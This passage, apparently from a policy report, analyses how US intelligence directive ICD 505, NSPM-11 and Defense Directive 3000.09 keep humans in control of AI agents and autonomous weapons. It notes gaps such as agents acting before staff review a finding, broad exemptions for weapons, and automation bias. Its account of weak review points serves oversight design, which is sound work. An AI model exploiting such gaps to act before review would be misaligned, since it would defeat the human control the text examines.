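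ICD 505's controls are strongest before and after a run. Agencies must approve an AI system for its particular use, enter models in a central registry, test for unexpected changes in performance and audit the results. During a run, the directive relies on the right of staff to reject a finding. That right does little if the agent acts before anyone has read the finding, and the directive doesn't require the agent to wait. One agency might read it as requiring a hold, while another might think a review the next morning was enough.

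ICD 505 took its minimum safeguards from a memorandum that the White House has since rescinded, so it is unclear which still apply. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement policy on AI governance within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. Before NSPM-11, the ODNI was already drafting a framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, including for cybersecurity, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

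The Department of Defense is stricter about what happens before anyone uses an autonomous weapon. The senior officials must confirm that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They must review it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The hospital centre could apply nearly the same rule about repeat reviews to new versions of its model.

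The exceptions are wide, however. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they select only equipment as targets. Weapon systems that find, rank and propose targets are also exempt if an operator makes the selection. This second exemption relies heavily on the operator, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that a person choosing from a machine's list will always notice a bad entry.

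The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all weapons with autonomous functions, but it doesn't define "appropriate". Britain's formula, quoted in the Australian Army's professional journal The Cove as "appropriate human oversight", is no more precise. According to Just Security, American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 on the grounds that the right level depends on the circumstances. They had a point, since locking an account and disconnecting a hospital also call for different levels of human judgment. But someone still has to write down the level for each act, and outsiders can't see whether the Pentagon does this well. DefenseScoop reported in 2023 that the Pentagon refused to discuss how the review process applied to any particular weapon.

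The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023), and it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023). CNN reports that the law also sets no explicit limit on where AI may contribute to lethal targeting decisions, though it makes commanders responsible for them.

AI agents don't fit the directive's categories well. According to Just Security, it is unclear where a system that plans and carries out several steps would belong, since the definitions concern weapons and much of the agent's work happens before anyone aims a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS brief, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the assessment and the hand-off under the same review as the drone or missile. It would still not cover an agent that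 has no weapon but could do harm with other tools, such as a hospital's network switch.

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by early September 2026, but no new version appears to be public. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the bill, systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

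The draft bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could supply some of the missing evidence about which review points work, especially if it recorded what the reviewer saw and how long they had. The bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.
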